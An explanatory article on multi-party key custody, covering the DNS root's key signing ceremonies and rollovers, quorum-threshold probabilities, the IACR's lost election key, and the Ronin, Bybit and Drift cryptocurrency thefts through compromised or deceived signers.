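The CA/Browser Forum, a group of browser makers and certificate authorities, sets the Baseline Requirements for certificate authorities. An authority that creates a root key must follow a written script. A qualified auditor must witness the process or have a video of all of it, and must report on whether the authority followed its procedure. The authority also needs at least two trusted people to back up, store or recover a private key. But they can all be its own employees, and the authority does not have to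 broadcast the key's creation or publish the video.

The DNS root's operators therefore show the public much more. They also have a greater need to, because DNSSEC has only one root, whereas a browser maker that loses confidence in one certificate authority can remove it and keep the others.

Web certificates have a different safeguard, which covers what the authorities sign rather than how they keep their keys. Chrome and Safari reject new website certificates without proof of submission to public logs. Domain owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested. Resolvers require no similar proof for the root's key sets. If someone misused the KSK to sign a false key set and sent it to only a few victims, everyone else would still see the correct one.

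## Choosing the threshold, and what happens when keys or holders are missing

The DNS root's 3-of-7 rule for Crypto Officers is a compromise between a low threshold, which would let a few dishonest holders form a quorum, and a high one, which would let a few absent holders prevent a quorum.

### Two formulas

Suppose each of n holders is absent with probability a, independently of the others. An m-of-n group fails to assemble if no more than m−1 holders turn up, which has the probability

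P(no quorum) = Σ C(n,k) × (1−a)^k × a^(n−k), for k from 0 to m−1.

Here k is the number of holders who turn up, and C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. If each holder is corruptible with probability c, again independently, the probability that at least m of them are corruptible is

P(hostile quorum) = Σ C(n,k) × c^k × (1−c)^(n−k), for k from m to n.

Suppose a, the chance that a holder is absent, is 0.2, and c is 0.05, the dishonesty rate IANA assumes. Under a 3-of-7 rule, the chance that no holders come is 0.00001, that exactly one comes is 0.0004, and that exactly two come is 21 × 0.8² × 0.2⁵ = 0.0043. The chance that too few come is therefore about 0.5%. The table compares this with other rules.

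| Rule | No quorum | Hostile quorum |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 10% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 49% | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 4-of-7 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 5-of-7 | 15% | 0.0006% |

Each increase in the threshold is much harder to justify than the last. Going from 3-of-7 to 4-of-7 adds 2.9 percentage points to the risk of having no quorum and removes 0.36 points from the risk of a hostile one, so it is worthwhile if a hostile quorum would do more than eight times as much harm as having no quorum. Going from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 is worthwhile only if a hostile quorum would do about 600 times as much harm.

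The DNS root's 3-of-7 rule for activating the HSM seems reasonable even though the ratio for a signing root could easily be higher than 600. Three corrupt officers cannot activate the device without help from the staff, and officers have to assemble every few months to meet a deadline. Recovery Key Share Holders keep their cards outside the building and may never need to meet, so a 5-of-7 rule suits them better. If three of them are travelling, IANA can usually wait until they return.

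### When holders fail together

Both formulas assume that each holder's absence or dishonesty is independent of the others', which is rarely true. Colleagues answer to the same managers. Holders in one country are subject to the same courts, and those abroad may have to cross the same border. A fault in one model of smartcard can ruin every share stored on it, and a cancelled flight delays every holder booked on it.

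Even an unlikely event that affects all the holders at once can add more risk than all the individual causes combined. If there is a 2% chance that a border closure keeps all seven holders away, the risk of having no quorum under the 3-of-7 rule rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. Adding more holders who have to cross that border can't bring the risk below 2%. A shared cause can increase the risk of capture much more. If all seven holders work for one company, and there is a 1% chance that its managers would force them to cooperate, the risk of a hostile quorum under the 5-of-7 rule rises from 0.0006% to 1%, more than 1,600 times as high.

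An owner should count how many separate events, as well as how many people, it would take to stop or corrupt a quorum. Protecting against collusion can make it more likely that officers are absent at the same time. Officers from many countries are hard for any one government to coerce, but most of them have to travel. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Kim Davies (2020), who was in charge of IANA, called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a pandemic.

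### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost an election result in 2025 because it required all its key holders to take part in decryption. It votes with Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots. According to Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, members voted for directors and officers between 17 October and 16 November, and three trustees each held part of the decryption key. Revealing the result required all three parts. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key in what the IACR described as an honest mistake, so the votes could not be decrypted.

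Requiring all three trustees prevented any two from colluding to decide the outcome or read individual votes, according to the IACR's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written instructions for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

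At an absence rate of 20%, the new rule reduces the risk of failure from 49% to 10%. Trustees surely lose keys much less often than that. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of electronic voting, notes that the IACR has used Helios every year since 2010, so there has been one such failure in about 16 annual elections. If every election had three trustees and required all of them, that would fit a loss rate of about 2% per trustee, though a single failure is weak evidence. At 2%, a 3-of-3 rule fails in 6% of elections and a 2-of-3 rule in 0.1%. The improvement is proportionally larger for reliable trustees because two of them rarely lose their keys in the same election.

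But two trustees can now do what the old rule was meant to prevent. Readers pointed this out in the comments on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), and one suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead. With the rates in the table, 3-of-5 would be safer than 2-of-3 against both absence and collusion, though the IACR would have to find two more trustees.

The original rule was defensible for an election, because the IACR could repeat the vote within weeks but nobody can restore the secrecy of a ballot once two trustees have read it. The owner of a signing root has much more to lose from a missing key, because replacing the root means changing the trust anchor in every verifier.

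### A safe that would not open

In February 2020, a faulty lock stopped a ceremony for the DNS root even though the officers were available. On 11 February, the day before the ceremony in El Segundo, staff tried to open one of the two safes to fit a newer lock. The existing lock indicated that they had dialled the right combination, but the bolt did not move. Davies recalls that the team first had to consider whether the safe controller had forgotten the combination or misused the dial.

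A signing needs the contents of both safes, so a fault in either one blocks every possible quorum of officers. IANA had a complete replica facility in Virginia, and Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, said the ceremony might move there. Instead, a locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off mechanisms in the lock that made it harder to open. The team worried that the officers would have to fly home before he finished, which would have left the ceremony without a quorum even once the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late. In the previous ten years, IANA had solved every problem on the day of the ceremony.

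### The April 2020 ceremony

The February ceremony produced signatures that lasted until the end of June. The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April, but by then the pandemic had closed borders and grounded flights. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without a new signing, domain names would widely fail to resolve from July.

Only three of Culpeper's seven officers lived in the United States, and the others could not travel, so the 3-of-7 rule had in effect become 3-of-3. At a 20% absence rate, that change raises the risk of having no quorum from 0.5% to 49%. In fact, one of the three could not attend on the planned date.

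ICANN ranked four options:

- hold the ceremony as planned
- hold it by 8 May with the three American officers
- hold it by 19 June with staff from the Los Angeles area and no officers in the room
- stop signing the root zone and ask the operators of resolvers everywhere to switch off DNSSEC validation

ICANN's board approved the plans on 16 April, and IANA used the third option on the original date, in El Segundo. According to The Register (2020), ICANN had considered drilling three deposit boxes to get the officers' credentials, but the trouble with the safe in February made drilling less attractive. Instead, four officers, one more than the quorum required, sent their box keys to four different ICANN employees. Seven people were in the facility, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and all were ICANN or PTI staff. The officers followed on a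 private video call and could interrupt.

The team signed nine months of key sets instead of the usual three, so IANA did not need another ceremony until February 2021. It kept the extra signatures and released them to Verisign one quarter at a time. Pavez (2020), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced the last delivery on 16 November. Anyone who stole the extra signatures would also have needed one of Verisign's private ZSKs to forge records with them.

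### What IANA may do without the officers

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) describes several ways to keep the root zone signed when people or equipment are missing.

| What is missing | What IANA may do |
|---|---|
| The officers, while a facility is accessible | Postpone the ceremony if the signatures last long enough; otherwise use box keys that officers have sent, or drill the boxes on film |
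| Both facilities | Create a temporary KSK in an HSM somewhere else |
| The KSK in every HSM, while a facility and a backup survive | Restore the KSK with the recovery shares |
| The KSK in every HSM, and either the backup or the recovery holders | Create a new or temporary KSK |

If someone has stolen the KSK or worked it out from the public key, staff destroy the existing copies where possible and create a new key. They may drill the boxes in that case too.

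A temporary KSK gives IANA little power by itself, since resolvers do not accept a key just because IANA has published it. Drilling the boxes gives staff more power, because it lets them use the key that resolvers already trust. Staff must notify the officers that a ceremony is necessary, but they do not need the officers' consent. The procedure allows drilling when there is not "sufficient time" to reschedule before signatures expire, but it does not specify a number of days. Once enough officers can attend again, IANA must hold an extraordinary ceremony and give them new box keys.

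ICANN says the facilities were "expressly designed" to allow ceremonies with staff alone. Even before 2020, IANA had drilled the boxes of two officers who resigned. The officers' quorum is still a barrier to a burglar or one dishonest employee. But staff who act together can drill three boxes and use the published PIN, so they don't need to find three corrupt officers, which has a 0.4% chance.

The quorum therefore does more to reveal a breach by the operator itself than to prevent one. This fits Davies's statement that the design is primarily meant to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the KSK if it detects a breach.

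That reasoning depends on someone outside IANA seeing the evidence soon enough. Normally an officer might find a drilled box at the next ceremony in that building, about six months later. In an emergency it can take much longer, because the conditions that justify using the override also keep officers away. According to slides from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators, face-to-face ceremonies did not resume until 2022. Until officers return, outsiders have to rely on IANA's own recordings.

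The recovery shares are a real barrier because their holders take them home, so staff cannot get them by drilling a box in El Segundo. But staff need them only when no working HSM has the key. IANA could give the officers the same power by having them take home shares that the HSM needs for every signing. A border closure would then stop the signing unless the officers mailed their shares or signed jointly from where they were. Davies asked in 2020 whether the model should rely more on such "logical sharing" and less on people meeting in one place.

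### The case for an override, and the case against

The strongest reason for an override is that, without one, signing would stop if five of the seven officers refused to attend or a government prevented them from travelling. An outage would eventually follow. Suspending validation would avoid the outage but remove the protection the officers exist to guarantee. An operator without a written procedure would also have to improvise one under pressure, probably with fewer cameras and less advice.

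The main objection is that the operator decides when to use the override and also writes the rules. ICANN's Policy Management Authority, an internal committee, approved the revised procedures on 6 April 2020, 17 days before the ceremony that relied on them. The committee had no formal duty to seek public comment. Although ICANN could legally have done much less, it consulted the officers, the auditor, Verisign and several public mailing lists.

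The threat may also come from outside the operator. Both facilities are in the United States, so the same government could close the border to foreign officers and put pressure on the staff who remain. In *The Best Laid Plans…*, Damas, a community representative, says participants had long discussed whether war or unrest might lead the country to close its borders. He expected to watch a staff-only ceremony closely, since the representatives' role is to provide accountability. In March 2020, IANA proposed using the credentials without their holders, either by collecting the keys or by drilling. Sergey Myasoedov replied on a mailing list for DNS operators that this would "shatter confidence" in the model.

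Collecting the officers' keys should be treated differently from drilling the boxes, which needs nobody's consent. An officer who sends in a key has agreed to the ceremony and could have refused, so the April 2020 arrangement preserved the consent of a quorum even though its members stayed at home. Officers who cannot travel can usually still answer a telephone, so IANA could require three officers to approve any drilling remotely, and waive this only if it could not reach them. This would keep most of the benefit of the override and give the officers a say before the drilling, as well as a chance to inspect the damage afterward. However, five officers could again block a signing by refusing.

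Even without that change, the override seems justified for the DNS root, because an outage could affect users around the world and IANA can replace the KSK if it discovers misuse. It would be much harder to justify for a key whose first false signature could cause irreversible harm before anyone discovered the misuse.

### Replacing lost recovery shares

Everyone at a ceremony notices if an officer is missing, but a Recovery Key Share Holder can lose a card without realizing it. If each holder has a 2% chance per year of losing their card and nobody checks for ten years, there is a 12% chance that at least three of the seven cards will be lost, leaving too few to meet the threshold of five. If IANA instead finds and replaces lost shares at every annual inventory, the chance of losing three or more in any single year of that decade is about 0.3%.

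Losing too many shares does not immediately lose the KSK. The shares restore the wrapping key that protects the backups, but any working HSM also contains the wrapping key. If one survives, a quorum of Crypto Officers can activate it and have it split the wrapping key again for seven holders. The holders then destroy any old cards they still have, as after any refresh of Shamir shares.

IANA's key management policy requires one recovery procedure for the loss of two to four shares and another for the loss of more than four. The policy does not explain this boundary, but it may follow from the threshold of five shares. Somebody who finds five lost shares can restore the wrapping key, even if the key has since been split again, whereas four are not enough if the holders have destroyed the rest. The safe response to losing five or more is to generate a new wrapping key in the HSM, make new backups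 under it and destroy the old backups.

The dangerous period is between the loss of a third share and the creation of a new set. If the last working HSM fails during that time, nobody can decrypt the backups, even if they are intact in the safe. IANA would have to create a new KSK, which resolvers would not yet trust.

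## Replacing a root key that others rely on

IANA can create a new KSK in a single ceremony, but a resolver rejects the new key's signatures until it has a copy of the public key. So besides guarding the private key, IANA has to get the public key to resolvers it doesn't control, which are run by internet providers, companies and individuals all over the world.

Other zones can change their keys much more easily than the root can. When .org adopts a new KSK, the root zone publishes a signed fingerprint of it. Huston (2026) points out in *Rolling the Root Key* that the root has no zone above it to do the same. He says each root key stays in service for so long because there is no quick way to introduce a new one. The first two each signed for about eight years.

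A resolver's operator can install a new root key by hand or receive it in a software update. IANA publishes a file of current trust anchors for this purpose. DNSSEC can't authenticate the file for someone who doesn't yet have an anchor, so IANA signs it with a certificate from ICANN's own certificate authority. Many resolvers can also add the new key automatically, using the old key's signature to authenticate it.

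### How the old key introduces the new one

Automatic updating follows RFC 5011, an Internet standard from 2007. The table shows how it applies to the latest change, with dates from IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

| Date | Change in the root zone | What an automatic resolver does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2025 | KSK-2024 joins the key set, which KSK-2017 signs | Checks the signature and starts a timer |
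| 10 February 2025 | None | Trusts both keys |
| 11 October 2026 | KSK-2024 alone signs the key set | Checks the set against KSK-2024 |
| 11 January 2027 (planned) | KSK-2017 appears with a "revoked" mark | Stops trusting KSK-2017 |
| 22 March 2027 (planned) | KSK-2017 disappears | Nothing |

The timer runs for 30 days, or longer if the resolver may cache the first key set for longer than that. This ensures that the resolver receives the new key in at least two valid sets. If a valid set arrives without the new key during the wait, the resolver discards the key and has to start again.

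Revocation has no waiting period, but the old key must sign its own revocation. IANA must therefore keep KSK-2017 usable, and guard it, for three months after its last ordinary signature. During that time, most resolvers would still accept a false key set signed with it.

A resolver can adopt the new key through RFC 5011 only if it is running while the old key still signs. One that was switched off from 2024 until November 2026 trusts only KSK-2017, so it cannot verify a key set signed only by KSK-2024. A TUF client could download each root file it had missed, but RFC 5011 provides no archive of past key sets, so someone has to install the new key another way.

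### When the old key has been stolen

A resolver that updates automatically accepts a new key because it is signed with the old one, so a thief with the old private key can introduce his own key just as IANA would.

The 30-day wait gives only a little protection if the KSK is stolen. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that an attacker would have to control the infrastructure for over a month before resolvers trusted a bogus key. He would have to keep genuine key sets from reaching his victim that whole time, because a single one would reset the timer. But he can do damage much sooner by using the stolen KSK to certify a false ZSK, which the victim's resolver accepts at once. If he does keep control for the month, the resolver adopts his own key and keeps trusting it even after IANA revokes the stolen one.

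The remedy for a stolen root key is to have a second trusted key ready before the theft. If someone had stolen KSK-2017 in the spring of 2026, IANA could have started signing with KSK-2024 and revoked KSK-2017, because most resolvers had trusted KSK-2024 for over a year. IANA plans to keep each future key on standby for about two years, partly so that it can replace the active key early. A standby key is useful only if the thief did not also take it. KSK-2017 and KSK-2024 are in different makes of HSM, so a fault in one make would not expose both, but the same buildings and many of the same staff protect them.

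IANA creates each successor after the previous change, so once it revokes KSK-2017 in January 2027, resolvers will trust only KSK-2024 until they adopt the next key. If someone stole KSK-2024 during that time, IANA would have to rely on software updates and manual installation, as it would with an emergency temporary key.

### The first change, a year late

ICANN planned the first rollover for 11 October 2017. Shortly before that date, Verisign and ICANN began to study a new signal that resolvers use to report their trusted keys to the root servers. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address.

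ICANN postponed the root zone KSK rollover for a year. Verisign supported the decision and wrote in *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017) that there was no urgent security reason to replace the key. It also treated the signals from resolvers as a lower bound on the possible breakage, since many resolvers sent none. The operators used the extra year to contact providers that seemed unprepared and software developers who had not added the new key to their products.

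ICANN changed the root key on 11 October 2018. Four days later, its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, with failures far below the level that would have justified reversing the change. ICANN had heard of only two Internet providers with outages that the change might have caused. APNIC Labs, Huston's research group, thought this deserved further investigation with other data. Most people who lose their connection complain to their provider, so ICANN may never hear about it.

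Postponing the switch to KSK-2017 did little harm because nobody had stolen the key it was replacing. If the operators had suspected a theft, the decision would have been much harder, because every week of delay would have left the thief with a working key.

### An abandoned key and its successor

The root's operators originally planned to change the KSK every three years, which would have put the second change in 2021, but the pandemic prevented normal ceremonies until 2022. IANA generated a new key in April 2023. On Verisign's blog, Duane Wessels of Verisign and Roy Arends of ICANN explain that this key would have stayed in use after the manufacturer stopped supporting the HSMs that contained it.

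IANA abandoned KSK-2023, bought HSMs from another maker and generated KSK-2024 on them in April 2024. Since no resolver depended on KSK-2023, dropping it delayed the replacement by about a year but broke nothing. If IANA had noticed the problem after resolvers had switched to that key, it would have had to run unsupported devices or start another rollover immediately. An owner choosing an HSM therefore needs to add up the time to distribute the key, its years of use and any likely delays. KSK-2017, for example, was almost ten years old when it stopped signing.

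### Asking resolvers which keys they trust

Before the second rollover, researchers had two ways to estimate how many resolvers were ready, including the signal to the root servers that had caused the confusion in 2017. Wessels and Arends found that adoption of KSK-2024 jumped in February 2025, when the 30-day timers ran out, and passed 95% after about 500 days. The adoption curve was almost identical to that of the first rollover.

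These figures count resolvers rather than the people who use them. Huston notes that one resolver may serve millions of customers while another, like the one on his laptop, serves only its owner. The figures also omit resolvers that do not send the signal.

Huston and his colleague João Damas approach the problem from the users' side. They pay for online advertisements containing a script that makes the viewer's browser look up several specially constructed names. Each name includes a unique string, so a resolver can't answer from its cache. The advertisements appear about 35 million times a day, on devices across the Internet.

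The script first tries a name with an invalid signature. If the browser reaches the address anyway, at least one of the user's resolvers does not validate. The other names begin with labels that some resolvers recognize as questions about their trust anchors:

- "root-key-sentinel-is-ta-38696" gets a normal answer only if the resolver trusts key 38696, which is KSK-2024
- "root-key-sentinel-not-ta-38696" gets a normal answer only if it does not
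- two similar names ask about KSK-2017, to check that the resolver supports the test at all

The researchers' servers record which addresses the browser then tries to contact.

In April 2026, more than a year after the timers had run out, only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers appeared to have resolvers that trusted KSK-2024. Huston called this improbable. On 20 April, the researchers added the "not-ta" question about that key, and the figure fell to 12%, with another 7% apparently behind resolvers that did not trust it. A resolver answers "no" with a general error code, which prompts the user's device to try another resolver, and that one may not support the test. The added question probably also made more browsers drop out before finishing. The experiment therefore could not show that most users were unprepared.

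Shortly before the change, Huston and Damas gave a more plausible estimate. About 2% of some 13,700 networks reported that they did not trust the new key, and an estimated 60 million people used resolvers that did not trust it. This is compatible with 95% adoption among resolvers, because a few large providers can serve many users. The 60 million were the people at risk, some of whom would have had a second resolver to fall back on.

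They also found that the proportion of users behind validating resolvers was steady at about 39 to 40%, although one Bulgarian provider had stopped validating. The steady figure suggests there was no mass retreat from DNSSEC, but it is little evidence of what happened to the 60 million users. They make up only about 1% of the world's Internet users, so the total could have stayed within that range even if all of them had lost validation.

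### After 11 October 2026

KSK-2024 began signing at 14:00 UTC on 11 October. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN had also received reports of affected systems and was assessing whether the change was the cause.

The German newsletter Domain Brief found no major disruption after the root zone's key change, but its article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two likely cases of failure. An administrator reported that mail servers running older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so email was stuck. A user of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key. The newsletter warned that failures could appear late, because resolvers may cache the old key set for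 up to two days.

Operators can fix such a failure by installing the new key or by turning validation off. Both restore service, but turning validation off also removes users' protection, which they are unlikely to notice. Counting outages therefore underestimates the harm a rollover causes.

Failing to remove an old key causes no outage. KSK-2010 was revoked in 2019, yet about 0.5% of the resolvers that send signals still trusted it in March 2025, and about 3.5% did in July 2026. Huston suggests that some operating systems still include the key in their updates. Anyone who obtained KSK-2010's private key might still be able to deceive those resolvers, so operators need to securely destroy a retired root key even after revoking it.

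### Changing the signature algorithm

The next rollover will change the signing algorithm as well as the key. In February 2026 ICANN proposed moving the root from RSA to ECDSA, which produces much shorter signatures and is now more common than RSA in signed zones. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes the plan and the 12 public comments on it.

The root zone would contain both an RSA KSK and an ECDSA KSK for about two years, and its records would carry both kinds of signature, making DNS answers longer. If an answer exceeds 1,232 bytes, the server may have to truncate it, and the resolver must then repeat the query over TCP, which is slower. To save space, ICANN wants to shorten the RSA ZSK from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. A 1,536-bit RSA signature takes 192 bytes and an ECDSA signature 64, for a total of 256 bytes, the same as one RSA signature today. Verisign calculated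 that about 1–5% of answers would still exceed 1,232 bytes.

This reduction drew the most objections. Critics estimated that it would lower the key's strength for about three years, from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96, making an attack roughly 65,000 to 4 million times easier. ICANN replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, too short for an attack with current capabilities, and that the root once used an even shorter ZSK of 1,280 bits. Its Security and Stability Advisory Committee accepted the reduction but asked for an independent estimate of what such an attack would cost. ICANN considered the 110-day argument sufficient and did not include an estimate in its next steps. That argument depends on 110 days being too short for an attack, and an estimate would test this with little effort.

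Several commenters preferred to change the zone-signing key (ZSK) to ECDSA first, which would avoid the weaker RSA key. The advisory committee found that this would conflict with DNSSEC's rules about which algorithms must sign a zone. ICANN expects well-maintained resolvers to work anyway, but it was unwilling to risk hard-to-diagnose failures in older ones.

Michael StJohns, who wrote RFC 5011, argued that 70 days is too short to publish the old key's revocation and wanted two or three times as long, because some resolvers might still have an earlier key set cached. Others proposed waiting until signals showed that few resolvers still relied on the old key. ICANN answered that cached root zone records expire within days, and that the signals had been unreliable in 2019, when apparent reliance on the revoked key fell and then gradually rose again.

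IANA prepares extra signatures, like those from ceremony 62, in case it has to postpone or reverse a step. Commenters also worried that an attacker who obtained unused ones might replay them after the key replacement had passed that step. ICANN said that existing controls cover these signatures and that it would consider the concern. It accepted the advisory committee's criticism that the plan lacked criteria for extending a phase, and promised to publish some.

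ICANN decided to proceed without structural changes. It plans to begin in the second quarter of 2027 and, according to Domain Brief, to retire the RSA key in 2029. It also acknowledged that it had heard too little from the people who write and operate resolvers, whose work the plan depends on.

ECDSA will not protect the root against quantum computers. If the new key became the only key in use in 2029 and lasted eight years, like its predecessors, it would still be in use in 2037, two years after NIST plans to disallow such signatures. A three-year cycle would avoid this, but a post-quantum replacement would make the space problem much worse. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, almost twice the limit for an entire answer.

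## What the holders check before they approve

A thief can misuse a signing key without stealing it by getting its holders to sign for him. Threshold signatures and HSMs can ensure that a signature takes three holders, but not that the three have read the message or judged it independently. Several cryptocurrency companies have lost large sums this way. They protect their funds with the same m-of-n rules that protect signing roots, and a signature on a fraudulent transaction can empty an account within minutes.

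### Five signatures through one company

The games company Sky Mavis built Ronin, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum blockchain over a "bridge", which held their deposits on Ethereum and released them when at least five of Ronin's nine validators signed a withdrawal. Each validator was a server with its own private key.

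On 23 March 2022, thieves with five valid signatures withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains where the signatures came from. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and the thieves reached all four by compromising one employee, apparently through phishing. The fifth validator belonged to Axie DAO, an organization connected with Sky Mavis's game Axie Infinity. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis had asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions, and Axie DAO had authorized the company to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the thieves used it to obtain the last signature they needed.

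Nobody at Sky Mavis was watching for large withdrawals. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company discovered the theft six days later, after a user reported that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

### Counting independent holders

The 5-of-9 rule specified how many signatures were needed, but an owner also needs to know the smallest number of separate break-ins that would produce a quorum. To find it, the owner lists everything that can obtain a holder's signature, including employers, administrators, old permissions and shared software, and notes which holders each item reaches. The answer is the smallest number of items that together reach m holders, where m is the number of signatures required.

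The table does this for Ronin, on the assumption that the other four validators had nothing in common with Sky Mavis or each other.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Break-ins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, with nine separate operators | 5 | 5 |
| 5-of-9, with four validators at Sky Mavis | 5 | 2 |
| 5-of-9, with Axie DAO's permission also in force | 5 | 1 |
| 8-of-9, with the permission in force | 8 | 4 |
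| 8-of-9, with the permission withdrawn | 8 | 5 |

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, which makes theft harder but outages much more likely. If each validator is offline 5% of the time, independently, too few are online to approve a withdrawal about 0.003% of the time under a 5-of-9 rule and about 7% of the time under an 8-of-9 rule. The new threshold also let Sky Mavis stop every withdrawal, because it ran four of the nine validators. Under the old threshold, the other five were just enough to approve withdrawals without it.

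Ronin blamed the theft on the small number of validators, and the company planned to have 21 within months and eventually more than 100. Adding validators helps only if new operators run them, because one break-in at a company can compromise all the validators it runs.

Operators who have never met can also share a weakness, and adding more operators who run the same software does not remove it. Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, divides the keys to its vaults among validators. It lost $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, an account by a small website that relies mainly on the company's report, describes how the attacker registered a new validator with the minimum deposit. The validator never joined the group that signs, but it could connect to the machines that did. A flaw in a networking library they all used let the attacker run code on those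 machines and extract their key shares. The attacker then signed the withdrawals without any request from the network.

### A routine transfer at Bybit

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a "cold wallet" that it used only for occasional transfers. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain, made by a company called Safe, that released funds after checking signatures from several holders. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) says that three of the six holders had to sign, and presumes that all six were Bybit staff. Each holder had a separate key on a hardware wallet, a small device that signs messages without releasing the key.

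On 21 February 2025, three holders approved what they thought was a scheduled transfer to another Bybit wallet. They had signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the company's cold wallet. The new program gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they emptied it within 13 blockchain blocks, or about three minutes. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

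The attackers had started at Safe, where they compromised a developer's laptop on 4 February, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. They later altered the web page on which Safe's customers prepare and approve transactions. The page worked normally for almost everyone, but when one of Bybit's holders was about to sign, it still displayed the genuine transfer while sending a different message to the hardware wallet. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, a security firm, found the altered code on every computer used to sign the transaction but no sign of a break-in at Bybit. The attackers restored the original page two minutes after the theft.

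The hardware wallets received the false message, so the holders had a chance to notice it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said in a live broadcast about two hours later that he had not verified the transaction on his device. American Banker quotes his complaint that with such transfers "it doesn't exactly show the destination; it shows a lot of code."

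### What the signatures proved

The wallet's program worked as its designers intended. The three signatures proved that three of the registered keys had signed exactly the message the program received. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation says that outside researchers found no vulnerability in the wallet's program or the website's source code.

None of this could prove that the holders had seen the message, understood it or decided independently. All three holders relied on the same altered page, so an attacker could meet the threshold with one break-in at a company that supplied their software. A threshold signature or a quorum-controlled HSM would not have prevented this. The holders would still have used their shares to sign the same false message, or activated the HSM for what they believed was a routine transfer.

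Verifying the first holder's signature could still have exposed the fraud. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, infer from the altered code that the page restored the genuine transfer after each holder signed. The next holder therefore saw the genuine transfer alongside a signature for a different message. That signature would have failed verification against the transfer on the screen. Safe's server apparently did not make this check before passing the request on, though Rivas and colleagues confirmed that it now rejects such a mismatch.

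### Approvals that did not expire

The Bybit attackers needed three people to sign during one transfer. At Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, attackers collected approvals and used them later. They took about $280 million on 1 April 2026, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026). Industry experts suspected North Korea here too.

A five-member Security Council held administrative powers over Drift, and two signatures were enough to use them. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after somebody prepares it, which gives a thief little time to use an approval obtained by deception. But Solana offers durable nonces, which keep a signed transaction valid until somebody changes a value stored on the blockchain. These are unrelated to the nonces in Schnorr signatures. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* dates four durable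 nonces to 23 March. At least two council members signed transactions that used them, probably because someone had misrepresented what they were approving.

Drift had also protected its administrative powers with a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, between an approval and its effect. On 27 March it replaced the council's wallet because a member was changing, and the new wallet had no delay. Five days later, the attackers used signatures they had collected in advance to take over the council's powers. BlockSec (2026) puts the loss at about $285.3 million.

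The Drift case adds a lesson to those from Bybit, which is that a thief can use an approval for as long as it remains valid. Even if the holders check a request carefully against current circumstances, the thief can wait until those circumstances change. Each approval should therefore include an expiry time that the verifier or HSM enforces, and a change of holders or rules should cancel any outstanding approvals.

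### Which safeguards would have helped

The table estimates whether five common safeguards would have stopped each theft.

| Safeguard | Ronin | Bybit | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow, fixed form of message | No | Yes, with a list of permitted destinations | Partly |
| A display independent of the requester | No | Yes, if readable | Perhaps |
| A hash compared through a second channel | No | Yes | Probably not |
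| A delay with a right to cancel | Only with an alarm | Probably | Probably |
| Holders with different employers and equipment | Probably | Different equipment only | Unclear |

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than the company needed. Bybit mainly transferred ether and other tokens, but the wallet could also run instructions from any other program, and the attackers used this ability to take control. If the wallet had permitted only transfers, the holders could not have signed away control of it by mistake. The attackers could still have changed the destination of a transfer, so the wallet would also need to restrict where money can go. The wallet itself should enforce these limits, because at Bybit the attackers submitted the signed transaction directly to the blockchain, bypassing any check the company might have made after collecting the signatures.

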